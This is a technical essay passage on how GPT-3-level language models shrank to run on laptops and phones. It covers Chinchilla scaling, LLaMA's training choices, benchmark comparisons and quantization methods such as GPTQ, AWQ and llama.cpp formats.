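Developers can also slow this process by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. Cottier believes both delays slowed the spread significantly but doesn't estimate by how much. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier results on how performance grows with size, another developer would have made one of the same discoveries within about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Withholding the weights delayed others for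 longer, because training a replacement model cost millions of dollars.

### Controlling development or deployment

Cottier advised anyone who wants to limit the spread of such models to focus more on their development than on their deployment, which means running a model once it exists, because deployment was cheap. By Cottier's figures, a rented server running BLOOM could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240, while the same amount from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000. A propagandist matching 1% of Twitter's output for a year would need about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for staff. Even the largest use that Cottier considered realistic in 2022 would take about a fifth as much computing as developing the model had.

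In February 2023 Cottier withdrew the claim that deployment costs less in total than training. Figures from Google and Facebook had shown that large companies use more computing to run their models than to train them. Cottier still kept the advice because an operator can start small and expand, whereas a developer has to pay for nearly the whole training run before it has anything useful.

That reasoning held up well, but high development costs soon proved insufficient to control access. *LLaMA* puts the energy Meta used to develop its next family of models at 2,638 megawatt-hours, about twice the figure for training GPT-3. The comparison is loose because Meta's number covers several models and the experiments behind them. Still, few organisations could have afforded the project, and Meta, which could, then shared the weights. Limiting the number of developers reduces access only if every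 remaining developer keeps its weights private and secure.

Cottier also judged, with 90% confidence, that on 15 November 2022 nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. GLM-130B came close, but people had to apply for access. The judgment was probably right then, but it was out of date within four months, because Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and the weights leaked within days.

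Cottier left leaks and theft out of the study because they did not seem to have played a part so far. But Cottier recognised that an approved researcher could pass on OPT-175B's weights, and was only 60% confident that nobody had already posted them. Cottier also came close to predicting the kind of model that would leak. Using a formula that DeepMind published in March 2022, Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion weights could match GPT-3 with a third of the training computation if it trained on about four times as much text. LLaMA-13B is nearly that size.

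## Reaching GPT-3's level with fewer parameters

The DeepMind formula that Cottier used describes how to split a fixed amount of computing between a model's size and the amount of text it reads in training. The arithmetic behind GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP applies to any model of the same basic design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer who halves the number of parameters can train on twice as many tokens with the same compute. OpenAI prioritized size over data for GPT-3, training it on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

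OpenAI did this because its earlier measurements suggested that a developer with ten times as much computing power should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other companies did much the same. In early 2022, five of the largest models had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, and none had been trained on more than 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

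Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each.

In one set of experiments, the team fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the prediction error formed a valley when plotted against size. The smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of so much text, and the largest had read too little. The team also trained each size for several different lengths of time and recorded which run did best for a given amount of compute. Finally, it fitted a formula to all the results:

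prediction error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the model is trained on more text. Once either term is small, shrinking it further barely lowers the total error, so a developer does best to reduce both together.

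All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use roughly ten times as many of each. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually until training ends. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every model and measured results partway through. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training runs looked less effective than they were.

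By the new estimates, a model with 175 billion parameters needed about 4 trillion tokens and at least 12 times the compute that OpenAI spent. The rule of thumb also shows what OpenAI could have built with its actual budget:

6 × N × 20N = 3.14 × 10²³, so N ≈ 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens

DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. On MMLU, the exam of school and university subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark.

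Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they made only one comparison at full size. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. But the main result has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other teams also found that parameters and tokens should grow together, though the best ratio depends on the text, and models trained on better text need fewer tokens per parameter.

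### Why Meta went past the recommended ratio

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but this ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which Meta considered when it designed LLaMA. DeepMind recommended training a model with 10 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. *LLaMA* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

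LLaMA-13B also read 1 trillion tokens, or 77 per parameter. Its training took:

6 × 13 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

This is a quarter of GPT-3's figure. Meta's records of processor time show a similar reduction. Training LLaMA-13B took about 135,000 hours on A100 processors, compared with an estimated 809,000 for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3.

Under the 20-token rule, 7.8 × 10²² FLOP would have gone to a model of about 25 billion parameters trained on 510 billion tokens. That model would probably have been slightly better, but it would have needed 51 GB of memory at 16 bits instead of 26 GB, and about twice as much arithmetic per generated token.

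The extra training is done only once, but the smaller model saves computation on every token. Suppose Meta needed another 10²² FLOP of training to make the 13-billion-parameter model as good as the larger one. The smaller model saves about 25 billion FLOP per token, so the savings would equal the extra training after 400 billion tokens. A company with millions of users can process that many.

### LLaMA's scores against GPT-3's

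The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The prompts contained no examples, except on Natural Questions (64 per prompt) and MMLU (five).

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.0 | **80.1** | **79.8** |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 78.9 | 79.2 | **76.1** |
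| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | **70.1** |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| ARC, challenge (harder school science) | 51.4 | 52.7 | **47.6** |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | **56.4** | **57.2** |
| RACE, high school (reading exams) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 31.9 | **26.1** |
| MMLU, all subjects | 43.9 | 46.9 | **35.1** |
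| MMLU, science and mathematics only | 36.7 | **35.8** | **30.5** |

Bold marks a score below GPT-3's.

LLaMA-13B scored below GPT-3 on PIQA, OpenBookQA and the scientific part of MMLU, each time by little more than a point. Some of its wins were just as narrow. For the reasoning tests, Meta took GPT-3's scores from published papers instead of testing the model itself, so differences of a point or less mean very little. Overall, LLaMA-13B seems about as good as GPT-3, and sometimes better.

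TriviaQA is harder to judge because Meta tested LLaMA-13B on a filtered set of the questions, while OpenAI tested GPT-3 on the unfiltered set. Chinchilla, which was tested on both, scored 67.0% on the unfiltered set, above GPT-3's 64.3%, and 55.4% on the filtered set, slightly below LLaMA-13B's 56.6%. LLaMA-13B was therefore probably at least close to GPT-3 on TriviaQA too.

The label "GPT-3-class" fits LLaMA-7B less well. People also ran this smaller version on laptops in the first demonstrations, and it trailed GPT-3 on most of these tests. On MMLU, where guessing among the four possible answers gives 25%, GPT-3 scored 19 points above chance and LLaMA-7B only 10. A user might not have noticed the gap in casual conversation, since the model was good at answering questions about a passage, though its knowledge of academic subjects was much weaker.

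The models that ran on laptops in March 2023 roughly matched GPT-3, which dated from 2020, but OpenAI had since built stronger models. *LLaMA* quotes an MMLU score of 77.4% for one of them, code-davinci-002, which is far above LLaMA-13B's score.

### What the text contributes

The ratio of training tokens to parameters can't fully explain how well a model performs. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on about 24 tokens per parameter, close to DeepMind's recommendation, and with more compute than LLaMA-7B. Yet it scored 33.6% on MMLU, below LLaMA-7B, which has a third as many parameters.

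The choice of training text probably explains part of the difference, though the two models also differ in design. Meta used only public sources, and two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It removed repeated lines, non-English pages and low-quality text. It also trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those cited as references on Wikipedia, and discarded the rest. Meta thought that LLaMA's largest version fell behind Chinchilla on MMLU because it was trained on only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while DeepMind had up to 2 TB of books.

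Developers now put far more work into selection. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, collected 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages for its 2025 models, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It used one of its earlier models to extract text from PDF documents and others to write textbooks, exercises and computer code, which added trillions of tokens. An automatic system labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety. Qwen then tested different mixtures of the data on small models to choose one for the full training runs.

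Qwen trained the models first on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion more with a larger share of science, code and reasoning problems, and finally on a smaller collection of long documents. Qwen reports that each new model performed about as well as a previous-generation model with roughly twice as many parameters, with the 4-billion-parameter version matching the old 7-billion one, for example. Several things changed between the generations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training text alone.

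### GPT-3's score with less than a billion parameters

Qwen's smallest model of 2026, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 0.8 billion parameters, less than one two-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Qwen reports that it scores 48.5% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the original test. The corrected version doesn't seem to be easier, since all nine of the larger models tested on both versions in the Qwen3 report scored at least slightly lower on MMLU-Redux. Qwen3.5-0.8B therefore very likely passes GPT-3's MMLU score, and it is one of the smallest open-weight models to do so. Its weights take up 1.6 GB at 16 bits and fit on an ordinary phone.

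The comparison favours the newer model in one respect, because Qwen trained it further to follow instructions and answer questions, whereas GPT-3 had only the five examples in its prompt.

It is unclear whether a much smaller model can reach this level. A 0.35-billion-parameter model from the American company Liquid AI scored 20.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 29.7% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Liquid AI advises against using its model for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

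These small models have ratios far above both DeepMind's and Meta's. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on selecting training text, applies the compute rule to several of them. The table also includes the older models and Liquid AI's.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
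| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 150 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 9,000 | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-350M (Liquid AI) | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 5.9 × 10²² |

Qwen3-1.7B took more compute to train than GPT-3, although it has a hundredth of the parameters. A small model can therefore need a lot of compute to train even if it needs little to run, and a law that ranked models by training compute would place Qwen3-1.7B above GPT-3. Qwen3-1.7B scores 64.4% on MMLU-Redux, so Qwen got a more capable model for its compute than OpenAI had.

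### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers have tried to estimate a general rate from such examples. This is difficult partly because any given test is informative for only a few years. Early models all score about as well as chance, and later ones all score close to 100%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining results from about 40 tests and 200 models. The method, developed at the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, gives each model a number for its capability and each test a number for its difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, rising from chance towards 100% as the model's capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. This places models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The team compared the capability numbers with the compute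 that developers had used, and estimated how much of the progress came from better methods rather than more compute. They concluded that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year.

The uncertainty is large. The full paper also tracks the least compute any model had used to reach a given level. This method gave yearly reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the team considered it less reliable than its main estimate.

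LLaMA-13B doesn't fit a constant sixfold yearly reduction in training compute either. It came out 33 months after the GPT-3 paper, when that rate would have cut the compute needed more than a hundredfold, but it used a quarter as much as GPT-3. Meta deliberately used extra training compute to keep the model small, which explains part of the gap. Progress may also have sped up later. In either case, the sixfold figure is a poor guide to the period from 2020 to 2023.

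### The densing law

Someone with a phone or laptop cares more about a model's size than about its training bill. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured progress in size with a quantity they call capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score. Its density is that count divided by its actual number of parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

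To find the effective number of parameters, the team trained reference models of six sizes, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula much like DeepMind's. The formula predicts a reference model's error on the correct test answers from its size. Models this small mostly guess on difficult tests, so the team used stronger existing models to work out how error translates into a score. Reversing both steps let it convert any model's score into an effective size.

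Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 95 days. Their example is MiniCPM, a model with 2.4 billion parameters that matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B four months after Mistral-7B's release. They attribute the trend largely to more and better training text. A version published in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University (*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*).

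If density doubles every 3.5 months, the size needed for any given performance should halve just as often. LLaMA-13B passed GPT-3's MMLU score in February 2023 with 13 billion parameters, and three years of halving at that rate would reduce the requirement to about 13 million. Qwen3.5-0.8B, available by March 2026, also passes it, but with 800 million parameters, which is about four halvings instead of ten. A somewhat smaller model may pass too, but developers have not shown one anywhere near 13 million parameters that does. The law seems to describe the best models of each period better than it describes how small a model of fixed ability can become.

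Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing firm, similarly found that the Qwen3.5 models improved on the previous generation at every size below 10 billion parameters, but that the larger ones gained more.

The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Xiao and colleagues warn that many developers now add exercises resembling the test questions to their training text, and that some tune their models for popular tests. Both practices make newer models look denser than they are. OpenAI had no reason to train GPT-3 for MMLU, which came out later. The choice of tests and reference models also changes the measured rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate has much the same weakness, since their scale depends on published test scores.

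### Facts take up space

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers an explanation for why models might shrink more slowly. A model can learn a general method for solving equations or following instructions, and better training can fit that method into fewer parameters. But it has to store facts it can't work out, such as the year a particular university was founded, and earlier experiments suggest that a model can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of such information per parameter.

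Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from the capital of Portugal to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and used them to test open-weight models of many sizes. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If the densing law had applied to these questions, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

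In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran an earlier version of Li's analysis and found serious mistakes. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code didn't score models the way the paper described. Correcting these mistakes greatly reduced Li's estimates of the sizes of the leading closed models. But Li's finding of no improvement over time held up in every check they tried. They also call the densing law paper "very suspect", but point out that Li's result doesn't refute it for reasoning and programming, where small models have clearly improved.

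Liquid AI's smallest models show the same split. Between two generations of its 0.35-billion-parameter model, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 65% to 77%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge, rose from 19.3% to 20.0%.

At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could store up to 44 GB of facts and Qwen3.5-0.8B only 0.2 GB. GPT-3 was trained on so little text for its size that it probably stored far less than that, which makes the real gap smaller. Still, a model that outscores GPT-3 on MMLU may store far fewer facts about obscure people, places and events. Its user can partly make up for this by letting it search the web or a folder of documents. Disk space for documents costs far less than the fast memory that weights need.

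## Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantization also shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 possible values, and quantization limits it to far fewer. With 16 values, a common choice, each weight needs only 4 bits. Most quantization methods work on a model that is already trained, so anyone who has the weights can apply them without the developer's help.

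### Rounding a block of weights

llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, has a simple 4-bit format called Q4_0. It divides the weights into blocks of 32, as Kurt explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026). For each block it stores one shared number, the scale, and for each weight an integer from −8 to 7. Multiplying the integer by the scale restores the weight approximately.

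Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.080. Dividing 0.080 by 8 gives a scale of 0.010, and the program rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that. Five of the 32 weights might look like this:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.080 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.051 | 5.1 | 5 | 0.050 | −0.001 |
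| 0.033 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.030 | −0.003 |
| 0.006 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.010 | +0.004 |
| −0.004 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.004 |

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.005, except for weights between 0.075 and 0.080, which have no integer 8 to round to. The scale itself takes 16 bits, so the format needs slightly more than 4 bits per weight:

(32 weights × 4 bits + 16 bits) ÷ 32 weights = 4.5 bits per weight

An extra bit per weight doubles the number of available values and halves the typical error. One unusually large weight increases the error in the other weights in its block. If the first weight in the table were −0.80, the scale would be 0.10, and the other four would be restored as 0.10, 0, 0 and 0. In smaller blocks, a large weight affects fewer others, but the format needs more scales. With blocks of 16, it would take 5 bits per weight.

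### Outliers and LLM.int8()

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme form of this problem. For the processor to multiply 8-bit numbers, the researchers had to round both the weights and the numbers that represent the text inside the model. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, a few of the numbers representing the text were up to 20 times larger than the rest.

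A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 of these outliers for a passage of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six positions of the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The model depended heavily on them. Setting them to zero raised its perplexity (lower is better) by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for randomly chosen positions.

When a whole grid of numbers shared one scale, outliers made the rounding steps so large that many ordinary values became zero. This raised a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 of a 6.7-billion-parameter model rounded the same way.

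Dettmers and colleagues solved this by splitting the multiplication. Their software finds the positions that contain a value of 6 or more and multiplies those in 16 bits. It multiplies the other 99.9% in 8 bits, with separate scales for each row and column, and adds the two results. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored 12.45 again. The method roughly halves the memory a model needs, so OPT-175B or BLOOM can run on a server with eight 24 GB gaming cards, which is still far more hardware than a home computer has.

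### How GPTQ corrects its own rounding errors

Plain rounding did badly at lower precision. Rounding OPT-175B to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, worse than the uncompressed OPT-13B. At 3 bits, perplexity rose to about 7,300 and the model was useless. Frantar and colleagues, who reported these results, developed GPTQ to avoid such losses.

GPTQ aims to preserve what a grid of weights does to the text, even if some individual weights end up further from their original values. It runs 128 passages of web text through the model and records the numbers that enter each grid. If W is the original grid, Ŵ the rounded one and X the recorded input, GPTQ tries to minimize the squared difference between their outputs:

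‖WX − ŴX‖²

It goes through the grid column by column:

1. It rounds every weight in the current column.
2. It calculates how much this changes the grid's output.
3. It adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the change as possible.
4. It moves to the next column, and continues until none are left.

For example, suppose two weights, 0.033 and 0.054, always multiply nearly the same input. Together they contribute 0.087 times that input. Plain rounding to multiples of 0.010 gives 0.030 and 0.050, a total of 0.080. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.030, adds the missing 0.003 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.057 to 0.060. The total is then 0.090, which reduces the error from 0.007 to 0.003, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value.

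In a real grid, each weight shares its input pattern with many others to different degrees. GPTQ describes these relationships with a matrix, H = 2XXᵀ. When it rounds weight q, it changes the remaining weights in that row by:

−(rounding error of q) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

Here the rounding error is the original weight minus the rounded one. The formula puts most of the correction on the weights that can best make up for the error.

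An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, made such corrections, but it took about an hour on an image-recognition model with 25 million weights. Frantar and colleagues made three changes so the method could handle models thousands of times larger.

- The older method looked for the best weight to round next, separately in every row. On large grids, a fixed order turned out to work about as well. If all rows use the same order, the software has to update the inverse of H only once per column instead of once per weight. For one of GPT-3's square grids, this means 12,288 times fewer updates.
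- Changing the whole grid after every column left the processor waiting for data from memory. GPTQ works through 128 columns at a time and updates the rest of the grid only when it has finished the batch. This made it about ten times faster on very large models.
- Repeated updates to the inverse let small numerical errors build up, until some corrections pushed weights in the wrong direction. In models with more than a few billion parameters this almost certainly happened somewhere. GPTQ calculates the values it needs in advance, using a more stable standard procedure called Cholesky decomposition.

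GPTQ compressed OPT-175B in 4.2 hours and BLOOM in 3.8 hours on a single A100 processor. OPT-175B's perplexity rose only from 8.34 to 8.37 at 4 bits and to 8.68 at 3 bits. Its score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, was slightly higher at both settings than before compression, probably by chance.

The 3-bit version took up 63 GB (counting a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes) and needed another 9 GB of working memory for a text of 2,048 tokens, so it ran on one 80 GB A100 instead of five. The LLM.int8() version needed three A100s, and a 4-bit version would have been slightly too big for one.

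*G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTQ and its variants as still the de facto standard. The paper argues that GPTQ does not guarantee the best result for the whole model because it preserves the output of each grid separately. The paper's version compares the output of larger parts of the model and recalculates its corrections as it goes. It compresses an 8-billion-parameter model in 2.24 hours with 12.54 GB of memory, less than many gaming cards have.

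### What fits on a home computer

The memory formula gives these sizes for the weights alone:

| Parameters | Example | 16 bits | 4.5 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | GPT-3 | 350 GB | 98 GB | 66 GB |
| 13 billion | LLaMA-13B | 26 GB | 7.3 GB | 4.9 GB |
| 7 billion | LLaMA-7B | 14 GB | 3.9 GB | 2.6 GB |

Even at 3 bits per weight, a model with as many weights as GPT-3 needs twice the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's top gaming card. LLaMA-13B, which performs at GPT-3's level, fits easily in an ordinary 16 GB laptop at 4.5 bits. It then takes up 1/48 of the space that GPT-3 does at 16 bits. Having fewer weights accounts for a factor of 13.5, and storing each one in fewer bits accounts for a factor of 3.6.

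When Willison ran the compressed LLaMA in March 2023, nobody had checked how much ability it had lost. *quantize*, the guide to llama.cpp's compression tool, later reported that rounding to 4.5 bits per weight raised LLaMA-13B's perplexity from 5.25 to 5.39, or 2.5%, and LLaMA-7B's from 5.91 to 6.16, or 4.2%. The guide now labels these figures outdated, and perplexity doesn't translate directly into test scores, but with losses this small, the compressed LLaMA-13B was probably still about as good as GPT-3.

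The compressed 13-billion-parameter model also predicted text better than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter one, while using about half the memory. When memory is limited, a larger model stored in 4 bits per weight is therefore often a better choice than a smaller one stored in 16.

A developer that publishes a large model can't rely on its size to keep most individuals from running it, because others can compress it after release. Dettmers and colleagues added their compression method to a popular software library so that users could compress a model while loading it. Frantar and colleagues wrote that their work made very large models more accessible, "for better or for worse".

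### Protecting the most important weights

Some weights matter much more than others. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AWQ* by rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits while keeping 1% of its weight channels (the groups of weights that multiply the same input) at 16 bits. The original model had a perplexity of 10.86, which rose to 23.54 when every channel was rounded. Keeping the channels with the largest weights at 16 bits only lowered it to 22.37, but keeping those that received the largest inputs lowered it to 11.39.

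Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights makes software complicated and slow, so AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, stores all weights at the same precision. Before rounding, it multiplies the important weights by a factor and divides their inputs by the same factor to leave the result unchanged. The rounding error stays about the same size, but dividing the inputs reduces its effect on the result.

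With the scale of 0.010 from before, a weight of 0.033 rounds to 0.030, an error of 0.003. If AWQ doubles the weight first, 0.066 rounds to 0.070, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.035, an error of 0.002. On average, doubling a weight before rounding halves the error.

If the factor is too large, the enlarged weights cause the rest of their block to be rounded more coarsely. On OPT-6.7B, a factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92 and a factor of 4 gave 12.36. AWQ tries a range of factors on a small sample of text and keeps the one that changes the output least.

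Lin and colleagues compared the methods on Meta's LLaMA models, using blocks of 128 weights. These are the perplexities:

| Method | LLaMA-7B, 4 bits | LLaMA-7B, 3 bits | LLaMA-13B, 4 bits | LLaMA-13B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 5.96 | 7.01 | 5.25 | 5.88 |
| GPTQ | 6.22 | 8.81 | 5.23 | 5.66 |
| GPTQ with reordered columns | 5.83 | 6.53 | 5.20 | 5.64 |
| AWQ | 5.78 | 6.35 | 5.19 | 5.52 |

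At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.68 and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 5.09. AWQ did best in every column, but plain rounding was not far behind at 4 bits, and on LLaMA-7B it beat the original form of GPTQ. With small blocks, the choice of method matters much more at 3 bits than at 4, so early laptop users could manage with plain rounding at 4 bits.

GPTQ can also adapt too closely to its sample text. Lin and colleagues used medical abstracts as the sample and tested on business emails, and vice versa. GPTQ's perplexity was 2.3 to 4.9 points worse than when the sample and test text matched, while AWQ's was 0.5 to 0.6 points worse.

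### The formats in llama.cpp

People who download a compressed model for home use often get a file in one of llama.cpp's formats, with a name such as Q4_K_M. The 4 is the approximate number of bits per weight. The K marks a newer family of formats that group weights into super-blocks of 256, and the last letter stands for small, medium or large.

In the basic 4-bit K format, each super-block contains eight blocks of 32 weights. Every block has a scale and also a minimum value, so that its 16 steps don't have to be centred on zero. To save space, the format stores these two numbers in 6 bits each and adds two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block:

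(256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16) ÷ 256 = 4.5 bits per weight

This is the same as Q4_0, which has no minimum values. Files are larger than the formula indicates because the program keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. A newer edition of llama.cpp's *quantize* guide lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at an average of 4.89 bits per weight in Q4_K_M, which reduces the file from 16.1 GB to 4.9 GB. The smallest version listed averages 2.0 bits per weight, although its format's name refers to 1 bit. The guide also recommends using sample text to measure which weights matter most before compressing, much as AWQ does.

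### Training models for low precision

A developer can prepare a model for rounding through quantization-aware training, in which the model makes predictions with rounded weights while the software applies corrections to more precise copies. This gradually produces weights that still work after rounding. It takes far more computation than compressing a finished model, so the original developer is usually in the best position to do it.

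OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it carried out the last stage of training with over 90% of the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average.

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, two-thirds as many as GPT-3, and takes up about 65 GB, so it runs on one 80 GB data-centre card. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and takes up about 14 GB. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the smaller model runs on a 16 GB gaming card if the text it keeps in memory is fairly short.

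Both are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. This saves computation, but any weight may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a Qwen model of this type, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, takes about 62 GB at 16 bits per weight, 34 GB at 8 bits and 18 GB at 4 bits. Quantization is therefore especially useful for running these models at home.

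Google publishes quantization-aware versions of its Gemma models in llama.cpp's Q4_0 format. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is a 6.98 GB file, according to *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026). At 16 bits, its weights would take about 24 GB. When developers publish compressed files themselves, users don't have to compress the models or wait for a volunteer to do it.

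Researchers have also trained models with 4-bit arithmetic from the beginning. In *Quartet* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity 0.42 points lower than one rounded to the same 4-bit format after ordinary training.

Other designs restrict each weight to three values (−1, 0 and 1, times a scale) or only two. llama.cpp has a 1-bit format in which 128 weights share a 16-bit scale, for an average of 1.125 bits per weight. In this format, a GPT-3-sized model would take less than 25 GB and fit on a 32 GB gaming card. But the model would probably have to be trained for such weights, since plain rounding failed completely at 2 bits in Lin and colleagues' tests.

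### What gets lost

Quality losses grow quickly below about 4 bits per weight. Kurt tested Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B before and after compression. The table shows the scores as percentages, with llama.cpp's figures for the average number of bits per weight.

| Format | Bits per weight | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (exam knowledge) | HellaSwag (sensible continuations) |
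|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.30 | 74.1 | 79.1 | 62.3 | 73.5 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 68.3 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 71.9 |

Going from 4.00 to 3.64 bits per weight made the file only 9% smaller and lowered the mathematics score by almost five points. The initial compression to 4.00 bits had lowered the score by about as much, but it had made the file three-quarters smaller.

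Large models usually tolerate low precision better than small ones, so the models that fit most easily on a phone tend to lose the most from it. At 3 bits, GPTQ raised the perplexity of OPT-175B by 4% and that of OPT-6.7B by 37%. OPT-66B is an exception, since its perplexity rose more than that of the next two smaller models. Frantar and colleagues found that many units in its early layers did nothing, and suspected that this made it harder to compress.

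The amount of training text seems to matter too. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more text the model was trained on, and that further training can eventually make the rounded version worse. A plausible explanation is that heavy training makes fuller use of each weight. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, a developer of compression formats compares two 70-billion-parameter models. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on several times as much text as Llama 2, needs about one more bit per weight for a similar error. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

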